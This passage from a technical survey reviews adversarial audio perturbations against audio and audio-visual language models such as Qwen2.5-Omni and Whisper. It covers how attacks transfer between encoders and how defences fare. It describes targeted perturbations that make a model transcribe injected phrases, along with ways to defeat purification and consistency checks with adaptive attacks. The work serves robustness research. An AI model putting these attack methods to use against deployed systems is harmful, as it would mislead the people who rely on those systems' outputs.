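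They argue that the attack threatens other systems with the same encoder, but they tested no second model. They used the target's own encoder, and the target, Qwen2-Audio, takes no video. The same perturbation would plausibly work on an omni-modal model with an identical encoder, at least for questions about what someone said. The closest precedent is the earlier tests of adversarial illusions, in which images perturbed on OpenCLIP fooled ImageBind, which uses the same image encoder, every time.

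An encoder attack can also be weak. Sadasivan et al. used a universal perturbation to push Qwen2-Audio's features away from their clean values, without targeting a particular phrase. They measured how much the model's transcripts differed from its transcripts of clean speech.

| Cap ε | Word error rate, random noise | Word error rate, optimised perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 21% | 55% |

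At the lower amplitude cap, the perturbation had little more effect than noise. With a cap only twice as high, Ziv and colleagues got the model to transcribe whole phrases. Their search was longer and covered much more speech, which may explain part of the difference. If a perturbation is this weak on the model it was made for, its failure on another model is very weak evidence about whether attacks carry over.

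Sadasivan et al. tested whether their attack transfers between system instructions, the text that sets a model's behavior, but only on Qwen2-Audio. They replaced the model's default instruction with one to ignore background noise. The targeted attack still produced "Hey Qwen" in all ten attempts. In the untargeted attack, adversarial noise still made the transcripts far less predictable to the model than random noise did. So this attack doesn't depend on the exact instruction, which matters because developers write their own. Sadasivan et al. leave transfer between different audio language models to future work.

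### When the encoders are related

Attacks transfer between related speech recognisers but lose much of their strength. *Hearing the Unspoken* describes a generator trained to take the start of an utterance, predict the words that will follow, and produce a three-second perturbation to disrupt them. The signal-to-noise ratio in the disrupted stretch was 20 dB. The researchers also computed a universal perturbation for comparison.

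The table gives word error rates averaged over the study's twelve combinations of listening time and delay. Without an attack, the rates are about 2% for wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT and about 4% for Whisper-small.

| Attack and surrogate | On the surrogate | On the other self-supervised model | On Whisper-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator, wav2vec 2.0 | 21.4% | 11.3% | 4.4% |
| Generator, HuBERT | 19.2% | 8.4% | 4.4% |
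| Universal perturbation, wav2vec 2.0 | 13.3% | 8.5% | 4.6% |

About half of the errors that the wav2vec 2.0 generator caused on its own surrogate carried over to HuBERT. The two models have different weights, so transfer does not require a common starting point, but both learned from unlabelled speech, process the waveform directly and produce text in a similar way.

Some attacks also transfer between Whisper models. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, recordings optimised on Whisper-small produced a word error rate of 75.43% on that model and 52.96% on Whisper-large. But this attack rebuilds the speech with a vocoder instead of adding a small perturbation to the waveform. Ordinary additive attacks had at most moderate success on the other Whisper models, and much less when those models had defences.

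Ten volunteers who transcribed the attacked speech got only 5.47% of words wrong, so it was still intelligible. As a control, the researchers rebuilt the speech with the vocoder but without trying to cause errors. The word error rate was 6.6%, so the vocoder itself did not cause the errors on Whisper-small.

Both studies used recognisers without video. Their results make it plausible that an attack on Whisper-large-v3 would disturb Qwen2.5-Omni's encoder, but they don't show how much of the effect would remain after the encoder's further training, or how much clean visual input would reduce it.

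### When the encoders are unrelated

The last column of the table above shows almost no transfer from wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT to Whisper-small. The generator trained on wav2vec 2.0 raised that model's error rate by 19 percentage points, but Whisper's by only about 0.3. Even a version that received the actual words in the disrupted stretch averaged only 4.47%.

The researchers point to several differences that could explain this. Whisper takes a spectrogram as input instead of the raw waveform, was trained on transcribed speech, and predicts each word using the previous ones, so it can sometimes recover a word from context. The experiment changed all of these at once, so it doesn't show which one matters.

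It also doesn't show that Whisper is robust, since the white-box attacks described earlier fooled it on most inputs. These perturbations weren't suited to it. Similarly, Schwarzer and colleagues' hidden perturbations worked on the speech denoisers they were made for, but simple attempts to transfer them to other denoisers failed.

In the opposite direction, *Beyond Waveform Robustness* reports much stronger transfer. Recordings optimised on Whisper-small raised the word error rate to 42.12% on wav2vec 2.0 and 39.80% on HuBERT, while most additive attacks had little effect on either model. However, the attack alters features from WavLM, a self-supervised encoder similar to both targets, before a vocoder turns them back into sound. The attacker's access to WavLM might explain much of the transfer, and an attack that used WavLM without Whisper would be a useful comparison.

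An attacker who doesn't know which encoder an omni-modal target uses could copy this approach and combine several kinds of audio model. If one simple perturbation from one surrogate fails, that is weak evidence that the target is safe.

### The transfer tests in *SOUNDBREAK*

Hussain and colleagues tested transfer between three omni-modal models, using perturbations that lower the probability of the correct answer. All the targets received clean video. The table shows attack success rates.

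| Computed on | Tested on VideoLLaMA 2 | Tested on Qwen2.5-Omni | Tested on Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA 2 | 10.27% | 4.61% | 3.62% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.97% | 5.10% | 1.12% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 1.80% | 3.80% | 4.40% |

Hussain and colleagues conclude that transfer is limited, but the perturbations hardly worked even on the models they were made for. The perturbation computed on VideoLLaMA 2 changed 4.61% of Qwen2.5-Omni's answers, nearly as many as the 5.10% changed by the one computed on Qwen2.5-Omni itself. Loud noise alone might explain all of these rates, but the researchers did not measure its effect.

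A longer search on VideoLLaMA 2 with the same objective had a 93.15% success rate. Testing the resulting perturbation on the Qwen models would have been far more informative. Hussain and colleagues also don't report how many answers the encoder and combined attacks changed on other models.

The only reported measure for the encoder attack is the cosine similarity between clean and attacked features, where a lower value means a larger disturbance. The experiments included PANNs, a family of audio-only networks trained to label sounds, which could in principle serve as surrogates.

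| Encoder measured | Perturbation from VideoLLaMA 2 | Perturbation from Qwen2.5-Omni | Perturbation from Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PANNs | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

The published table doesn't specify whether its rows or its columns list the encoders that the perturbations were computed on, and Hussain and colleagues read it both ways in the same sentence. If the rows list them, PANNs would be an audio-only surrogate whose perturbations disturbed VideoLLaMA 2's encoder. But the paper describes PANNs as an external encoder for testing transfer and mentions no attack computed on it, so the reading above, in which the columns list them, is more likely.

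On this reading, the values depend mostly on which encoder is measured. The cosine is 0.74 to 0.77 for Qwen2.5-Omni's features and 0.93 to 0.96 for Qwen3-Omni's, whichever model the perturbation came from. Using the target model's own weights therefore made almost no difference in the searches on the Qwen models, which is further evidence that those searches failed. Only VideoLLaMA 2 was clearly more sensitive to its own perturbation than to the others.

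### From a model with video to Whisper

Hussain and colleagues also added the VideoLLaMA 2 perturbations to read speech and gave the resulting audio to Whisper-large-v2. This tests transfer from an omni-modal model to an audio-only one, whereas an attacker with an audio-only surrogate would need transfer in the other direction. The table shows the results for four of the seven objectives and the SI-SNR reported for each perturbation.

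| Objective | SI-SNR | Added word error rate on Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| Output | −11.48 dB | 97.2 points |
| Combined | −6.23 dB | 49.1 points |
| Encoder | −1.77 dB | 95.9 points |
| Vision attention | −1.02 dB | 10.0 points |

They conclude that Whisper responds mainly to the size of the distortion, but the figures don't fit that explanation well. The encoder perturbation has only about 1.2 times the energy of the vision-attention perturbation, yet it added almost ten times as many errors. The combined perturbation has nearly three times the energy of the encoder perturbation but added about half as many errors. The exact SI-SNR will differ on speech, but the ranking should be similar because each perturbation is the same for every clip.

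The encoder perturbation may contain a pattern that disrupts both BEATs and Whisper, or it may just have more energy at speech frequencies. Testing noise with the same loudness and frequency mix would help distinguish these explanations. If the optimised perturbation did much more harm than the noise, this would be an example of strong transfer between unrelated encoders, although the perturbation is loud enough for anyone to hear.

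Testing attacks made on audio-visual models against Whisper can't replace the missing test of whether audio-only attacks work on audio-visual models. Whisper receives no video, so its errors don't show which mistakes a clean video would prevent. Its task also depends entirely on speech, which a loud sound can mask, while many questions about a video don't depend on speech.

### Transfer between fusion networks

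Zhang and colleagues measured transfer among the eight small fusion networks they trained on Kinetics-Sounds. With FGSM, 78.3% of attacks succeeded on the surrogate and an average of 31.7% on the other seven. When they calculated the gradient over several copies of each clip with random stretches removed, the average rose by up to 13.8 percentage points.

However, they altered both sound and picture, so the targets had no clean stream. The surrogate also had a visual branch, unlike an audio-only model. All eight networks learned the same task from the same clips, which probably made transfer easier.

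Three of the seven targets had the same type of audio network as the surrogate, and four had a different type. Zhang and colleagues report only the average. Separate results for the two groups would have given some idea of whether attacks transfer better between models with similar audio branches.

### An experiment that would answer the question

Two surrogates and two targets would be enough for a first test:

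| Surrogate | VideoLLaMA 2 as target | Qwen2.5-Omni as target |
|---|---|---|
| BEATs | Related encoder | Unrelated encoder |
| Whisper-large-v3 | Unrelated encoder | Related encoder |

BEATs may be easier to attack than Whisper, and one target may be more vulnerable than the other. These differences largely cancel out when the tester compares the average success rate of the related pairs with that of the unrelated pairs, because each surrogate and each target appears once in each group. If the attack succeeds on 40% and 30% of clips in the related pairs (an average of 35%) and on 15% and 5% in the unrelated pairs (an average of 10%), using a related surrogate raises the success rate by about 25 percentage points.

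To test a surrogate that shares the target's encoder, the tester can copy the target's audio encoder, keep it frozen and train a small sound classifier on top. An attacker using this audio-only surrogate would still know nothing about the target's language model or how the target combines the streams.

MMA-Bench clips would be suitable because they show the source of each sound, and the benchmark has separate questions about the sound and the picture. For each clip, the tester chooses a wrong class and computes a perturbation that makes the surrogate recognise that class in the sound. The target then receives the perturbed sound with its original video, with no video, and with a video of a third class.

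Suppose the clip shows a barking dog, the attacker's target class is "siren", and the mismatched video shows a violin. The question is which object is making the sound, and the table gives invented figures for how often the answer is "siren".

| Video | Control perturbation | Attack | Actual siren recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 47% | 90% |
| Dog | 1% | 10% | 25% |
| Violin | 2% | 38% | 70% |

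With no video, the attack adds 45 percentage points to the control, so the perturbation transfers between the encoders. When the video shows the dog, the attack adds only 9 points, which means the clean video prevents 80% of the effect. When it shows the violin, the attack adds 36. In this example, the protection comes mainly from a picture that supports the right answer. If the violin had protected the model as well as the dog did, the more likely explanation would be that any video makes the model give less weight to sound.

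The last column gives the results when the tester openly replaces the soundtrack with a siren recording. By the formula for a shared encoder, a perfect imitation of a siren would achieve roughly the same results. If the attack does much worse than the recording even without video, the encoders are probably too different for the attack to carry over.

The control perturbation should come from the same surrogate and the same kind of search, at the same SI-SNR, but target another wrong class, such as "piano". It then has the same loudness as the attack and similar artefacts, and differs only in the intended class. The tester should also try random noise with the same loudness and mix of frequencies, to measure how much accuracy the model loses from noise alone.

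Counting answers that match the attacker's class also helps when the video doesn't match the sound. An attack success rate would depend on few clips there, because Qwen2.5-Omni answered only 25.16% of MMA-Bench's sound questions correctly with mismatched video. With 1,000 clips in each condition, a difference between 3% and 6% would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. Many of the differences in *SOUNDBREAK*'s transfer table are no larger than that.

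Before testing transfer, the tester should confirm that the perturbations work on the surrogate and run a white-box attack on the target with the same budget. If, with the video present, the white-box attack succeeds on 95% of clips and the transferred attack on 10%, the model's protection depends on its weights staying secret. If both attacks fail with the video present but the white-box attack succeeds without it, the video is probably protecting the model.

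The tester should also compute one perturbation on BEATs and Whisper together, because combining two types of network greatly improved transfer to AudioCLIP in tests of adversarial illusions. An attacker who doesn't know which encoder the target uses would probably try the same with sound.

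## Hardening a model and checking that the gain is real

A developer who wants to protect a model can clean its input, retrain its encoders, correct the encoders' features, retrain the whole model or check its answers. Researchers have tested all these kinds of defence, but often on images or sound alone. They measured some of the reported gains with perturbations computed on the undefended model. A defended model may resist those perturbations but be just as easy to attack with new ones computed on it.

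An adaptive attack avoids this problem because the attacker recomputes the perturbation with the defence in place. If D is a defence that processes the sound before the model F, the search becomes

maximise L(F(D(a + δ), v), y) over δ, with |δ_i| ≤ ε.

The gradient now passes through D as well as F. If the defence changes the model's weights instead, the attacker uses the new weights.

### Cleaning the input

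Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, clean images before ImageBind processes them. Their method needs no training and has three steps:

- Pass the image through a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a partly random code and rebuilds it. The rebuilt image keeps the main content but loses much of the fine detail on which a perturbation depends.
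- Repeat this with new random numbers to get ten rebuilt images.
- Run ImageBind and the application on each of them, and take the most common answer.

They tested it on photographs perturbed to create adversarial illusions, again using a classifier to label the pictures that BindDiffusion generated from them.

| Treatment of the photograph | Attacker's label, attacked | Correct label, attacked | Correct label, no attack |
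|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 42% |
| JPEG compression | 0% | 25% | 37% |
| Random geometric distortion | 0% | 32% | 36% |
| VAE, one image | 0% | 22% | 43% |
| VAE, ten images and a vote | 0% | 43% | 46% |

Even JPEG compression stops the attacker from choosing the label. The full method is better at restoring the correct label, but the vote seems to be the reason, since a single pass through the VAE does slightly worse than JPEG. Akbarian and colleagues do not report a vote over ten random geometric distortions, which might have worked just as well.

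The reported increase in computing time is below 2%, because the VAE takes 0.3 seconds and the rest of the process takes 18.3. But the vote requires an answer for each of the ten images, and generating those answers one after another would take about three minutes.

The table covers only perturbations computed without the VAE. In a separate adaptive test, Akbarian and colleagues passed the gradient through the VAE and ran the search for 3,000 steps. An attack counted as successful when the image's cosine with the attacker's text reached 0.8. Undefended images generally reached this in fewer than 1,000 steps, but no defended image reached it in all 3,000, and most stayed below 0.19. That is also well below 0.52, the average cosine at which attacks on the undefended system had changed the generated picture, so the strict threshold doesn't explain the result.

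It is less clear whether the search was good enough. Akbarian and colleagues write that the VAE disrupts the gradients. If so, the search may have missed harmful perturbations. An attacker can get around this by averaging the gradient over several random rebuilds at each step, or by running the image through the VAE as usual but computing the gradient as if the VAE had left it unchanged. The second method is a reasonable approximation because rebuilding an unperturbed photograph barely changes its ImageBind vector (the cosine is 0.93). A search that doesn't use gradients, such as Square, would be a further check.

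All of these tests used images. Akbarian and colleagues describe the method as scalable across modalities, but for sound this is only a suggestion.

### Retraining the encoder

Lu (2025), in *RLBind*, retrains LanguageBind's encoders for images, sound, thermal images and video, one at a time, and leaves the text encoder unchanged. Let φ₀ be the original encoder and φ the new one. The first stage needs no labels and solves

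minimise over φ: the average of max_δ ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖², with |δ_i| ≤ ε.

The new encoder thus learns to give an attacked recording the features that the original encoder gave the clean one.

The second stage uses labels. With C classes, a text vector t_c for each class and scores s_c(x) = φ(x) · t_c, the loss is

CE(x) + CE(x + δ) + λ · (1/C) Σ_c (s_c(x) − s_c(x + δ))²,

where CE is the usual classification loss (cross-entropy) and λ sets the weight of the last term. That term aligns the clean and attacked inputs by giving them similar scores for every class, including the wrong ones.

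Lu measured the contribution of each part on images. With only clean images in the loss, accuracy was 79.84% without an attack and 26.66% under an attack capped at 2/255. Adding attacked images changed these figures to 74.80% and 56.12%, and adding the alignment term raised them only slightly, to 75.43% and 56.76%. Most of the gain therefore comes from ordinary adversarial training, which lowers accuracy on clean images by about five points.

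The table shows the results for sound and video when the encoder trained on perturbations capped at 4/255.

| Encoder | Sound, clean | Sound, 2/255 | Sound, 4/255 | Video, clean | Video, 2/255 | Video, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LanguageBind | 94.75% | 19.45% | 14.25% | 42.74% | 1.21% | 0.13% |
| After the first stage | 83.75% | 26.25% | 14.50% | 32.10% | 26.81% | 23.83% |
| After both stages | 92.50% | 34.25% | 18.00% | 51.58% | 38.95% | 32.63% |

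For sound, the gain at 4/255 is 3.75 points, or 15 of the roughly 400 test clips. This may overstate the gain, because Lu used only one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. In tests by Liao and colleagues on different clips, the full set had cut the original LanguageBind to 4.1% at the same cap.

The gain for video is much larger, but the original encoder was tested on the whole test set and the final one on at most ten clips per class. Thermal images have just two classes, so the same limit leaves about 20 images. One version of the final encoder scored exactly 90% on them with no attack and at both caps, which probably means 18 out of 20 each time.

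The cross-modal alignment in the method's full name is alignment with the text of the class names. None of the tests paired an attacked sound with a clean picture.

### Correcting the features

Liao and colleagues leave the encoder φ frozen and add a small network h, called a projection head, that processes the encoder's features. Training a head on a single GPU took less than three hours for most kinds of input and about 16 hours for video.

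In the first stage, the head learns to reproduce the encoder's features for clean inputs by minimising

‖h(φ(x)) − φ(x)‖².

In the second stage, it trains on adversarial examples with a cap of 8/255. Liao and colleagues compare three losses for this stage:

- The L2 loss is ‖h(φ(x + δ)) − h₁(φ(x))‖², where h₁ is a frozen copy of the head from the first stage. It pulls the features of the attacked input back to those of the clean one.
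- The cross-entropy loss rewards the head for moving an attacked input closer to the fixed vector of its correct class than to those of other classes.
- The InfoNCE loss is contrastive, like the one used to train ImageBind. It pulls together clean and attacked inputs of the same class and pushes different classes apart.

The table shows the results for UniBind on the environmental sounds of ESC-50.

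| Head | Clean | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6% | 7.7% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| L2 | 19.5% | 22.5% | 28.2% | 30.9% |
| Cross-entropy | 40.1% | 35.4% | 45.6% | 48.3% |
| InfoNCE | 63.5% | 18.6% | 18.6% | 15.1% |

The cross-entropy head appears to raise accuracy under the strongest attack from 1.5% to 48.3% but lower accuracy on clean sound by 30.5 points. A lighter version that trained only small additions to the head's weights kept clean accuracy at 70.5% but scored just 2.3% at 8/255.

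### Why 48.3% is too good to be true

An attacker with a cap of 8/255 can also choose a smaller perturbation, or none at all. A model is robust on a clip only if it answers correctly whichever of these the attacker chooses. If A(ε) is the share of clips on which it is robust, then

A(8/255) ≤ A(4/255) ≤ A(2/255) ≤ A(0).

The cross-entropy head's scores break this rule. Its accuracy is 40.1% on clean sound but 48.3% under the strongest attack, so the attack was less effective than leaving the clips unchanged. If the scores come from the same clips, the head's true robust accuracy at 8/255 is at most 35.4%, its score at 2/255, and could be far lower.

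The test perturbations almost certainly came from a model other than the one tested, most likely the original encoder without the new head. The standard AutoAttack program counts every clip that the model misclassifies without an attack as a failure. If it had attacked the encoder and the new head together, accuracy under attack could not have exceeded the clean accuracy of 40.1%, even with a weak search, but the reported figure is 48.3%.

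The paper doesn't make clear whether Liao and colleagues computed the adversarial examples through the new head. Their formulas for the L2 and cross-entropy losses include the head in the attacker's search, but they describe the training examples in their experiments as generated offline. They do not say that they recomputed the test examples through the new head, and the paper links to no code that would show what they did.

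Reusing perturbations made against the original encoder could also explain why accuracy rises with perturbation size. The original attack pushes the features away from the vector of the correct class, so the direction of the push contains information about that class. A head trained on such examples can learn to use this information, which is clearer when the perturbation is larger. The head scored best at 8/255, the cap used in its training.

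The results are even more extreme for thermal images, which have two classes, "person" and "background". The original model was right on only 0.2% of them at 8/255, so reversing its answer on every attacked picture would be right 99.8% of the time. The cross-entropy head may have learned to do roughly that, since its accuracy was 74.5% on clean pictures and 98.6% at 8/255. It could no longer rely on the same signal if an attacker recomputed the perturbation against it.

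The result for sound may have a second problem. Liao and colleagues trained on all 2,000 recordings in ESC-50 because the dataset is small, and they tested on 1,000, so the head may have seen the test clips during training.

A proper test would take little extra work:

- Treat the encoder and head as one model and pass the gradient through both. The head is small, so each step costs hardly more than before.
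- Use clips that the head has not seen, and run a new search at each cap.
- Also try the old perturbations and the clean clips, and count a clip as correct only if the model gets it right every time.
- Raise the cap until accuracy approaches zero, to confirm that the search works.

Such an attack might well succeed, because a head can't restore information that the encoder has lost. If a perturbed dog recording and a genuine siren recording produce the same features, so that φ(a + δ) = φ(b), then h(φ(a + δ)) = h(φ(b)) for every head h. The features don't need to match exactly, and the attacks by Dou and colleagues already move one recording's features towards those of another. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a frozen encoder may not be enough when an attack badly corrupts its features.

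### Training the whole model

In full adversarial training, the developer recomputes the perturbations against the current weights at every training step, so they never become outdated. Ten steps of PGD require ten extra forward and backward passes through the network for each batch, so training takes about eleven times as long. With FGSM, it takes about twice as long.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues tried to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training in their 2025 study of fusion networks. They compute the perturbations more efficiently and make the training examples harder as training proceeds. They report that this improved both robustness and training speed on Kinetics-Sounds. However, their main attacks alter both streams, so the gain may not apply when only one is attacked.

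For omni-modal models, researchers have tried a method that takes less compute, fine-tuning on clips whose audio and video contradict each other. Chen and colleagues took 1,207 matching clips and made ten copies of each with wrong soundtracks, for a total of 13,277 clips. They then trained Qwen2.5-Omni to answer MMA-Bench's visual and sound questions about them. They showed the model each matching clip ten times as often as each mismatched one, so that it saw equal numbers of matching and mismatched examples. The table shows its accuracy on MMA-Bench.

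| Question | Other stream | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | Matching sound | 76.68% | 94.68% |
| Visual | Silence | 71.49% | 95.30% |
| Visual | Wrong sound | 58.72% | 94.37% |
| Sound | Matching video | 46.60% | 88.14% |
| Sound | Black frames | 33.74% | 82.52% |
| Sound | Wrong video | 25.16% | 79.79% |

After fine-tuning, a wrong soundtrack lowered accuracy on visual questions by only 0.9 points compared with silence, so the sound hardly misled the model about the picture anymore. Fine-tuning also reduced the model's accuracy at identifying the picture from black frames, from 45.28% to 8.51%, because the model no longer guessed the answer from the sound.

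In another run, Chen and colleagues trained the model on 29 of the 58 classes. Its accuracy on sound questions with the wrong video rose from 24.6% to 55.1% for the classes it had not trained on, and from 27.4% to 53.1% for those it had. The gain on the untrained classes shows that the model did not simply memorise the classes.

Fine-tuning helps much less against a voice that announces a wrong answer. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate for Qwen2.5-Omni on WorldSense from 60.6% to 52.0%. The attack had raised the rate by about 43 points over clean clips, and fine-tuning removed only a fifth of that increase.

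Nor do these results show that fine-tuning protects against an optimised perturbation. Chen and colleagues kept the visual encoder frozen, so a perturbation that disturbs its features should still do so. The tests of defences on pretrained models leave the same gap:

| Defence | What the tester altered | Clean second stream | Perturbation recomputed with the defence in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purification (Akbarian and colleagues) | Images | No | Yes, in a separate test |
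| New encoders (Lu) | Images, sound, thermal images and video, separately | No | Not specified |
| Projection heads (Liao and colleagues) | Six kinds of input, separately | No | Almost certainly not |
| Fine-tuning (Chen and colleagues) | One stream, by swapping in a natural recording | Yes | No optimised perturbation |

### Comparing the answers from each stream

Another option is to leave the model unchanged and check its answers. The system runs the model on the sound alone, the picture alone and both together, and answers only if all three results agree. The two single-stream runs together process the same input as the joint run, so the check roughly doubles the computation.

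In return, it limits what a single-stream attack can do. If an attacker alters only the sound, the model's answer from the picture alone stays the same. The system never gives a different answer, so it can give a wrong answer only if the model already gives that answer from the picture alone. On MMA-Bench, Qwen2.5-Omni misidentifies the picture in 28.5% of clips when the sound is silent, or 4.7% after the fine-tuning described above. These figures are upper limits on the rate of wrong answers, even under adaptive attacks, because changing the sound can't affect a run that leaves it out. An attacker can still make the system refuse to answer.

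The main drawback is false alarms. Qwen2.5-Omni identifies 71.49% of the matching clips from the picture alone and 33.74% from the sound alone. So in at least 37.75% of these clips, the picture gives the right answer and the sound gives a wrong one, and the system would reject them all even though nobody has tampered with them. After fine-tuning, accuracy rises to 95.30% from the picture and 82.52% from the sound, and the minimum share of false alarms falls to 12.8%.

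Even a false-alarm rate of 12.8% is too high when attacks are rare. If an attacker alters 100 out of 100,000 clips and the check catches all 100, it also raises about 12,800 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine.

Ordinary videos would cause more false alarms than the MMA-Bench clips, which people had selected for a clear match between sound and picture. During that selection, Chen and colleagues ran a similar check on 3,518 clips. They asked Qwen2.5-Omni whether the labelled object was visible with the sound removed and audible with the frames blacked out, then repeated both questions with the full clip. 1,102 clips (31%) passed all four tests, so a system that treated every failure as tampering would have flagged the other 69%.

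Some of those failures were the model's own mistakes, but sound and picture also disagree for legitimate reasons. A dog may bark off screen, a narrator may talk about something that isn't shown, or an editor may add music. A stricter threshold can't separate these cases from an attack, because the sound and picture really don't match.

Asking the model directly whether the sound matches the picture would take less compute, but Qwen2.5-Omni's answers are unreliable. On the yes-or-no matching questions in AVHBench, a test of audio-visual hallucinations, it scored 49.57% both before and after fine-tuning, which is no better than guessing.

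The limits and false-alarm rates above are calculated from Chen and colleagues' scores, not measured by running the three-way check under attack. Researchers have tested related checks on smaller models. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks On Audiovisual Speech Recognition* proposes measuring how well the sound and lip movements are synchronized and treating a low score as a sign of tampering, and reports that this detects attacks effectively. Legitimate disagreement is less of a problem here because a visible speaker's lips normally match the speech, although dubbing would still cause false alarms. An attacker who knows about the check could add the synchronization score to the loss and search for a perturbation that keeps that score high.

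With only two streams, a defender also can't tell from a disagreement which one the attacker altered. Yang, Lin and colleagues trained a network that recognizes kitchen actions from three streams to find the stream that disagrees with the others and block its information. They report that this improved accuracy under single-stream attacks by 7.8% to 25.2% over earlier methods without reducing it on clean clips. An omni-modal model that takes only sound and video has no third stream to compare against, so its developer would have to decide in advance which of the two to trust for each kind of question.
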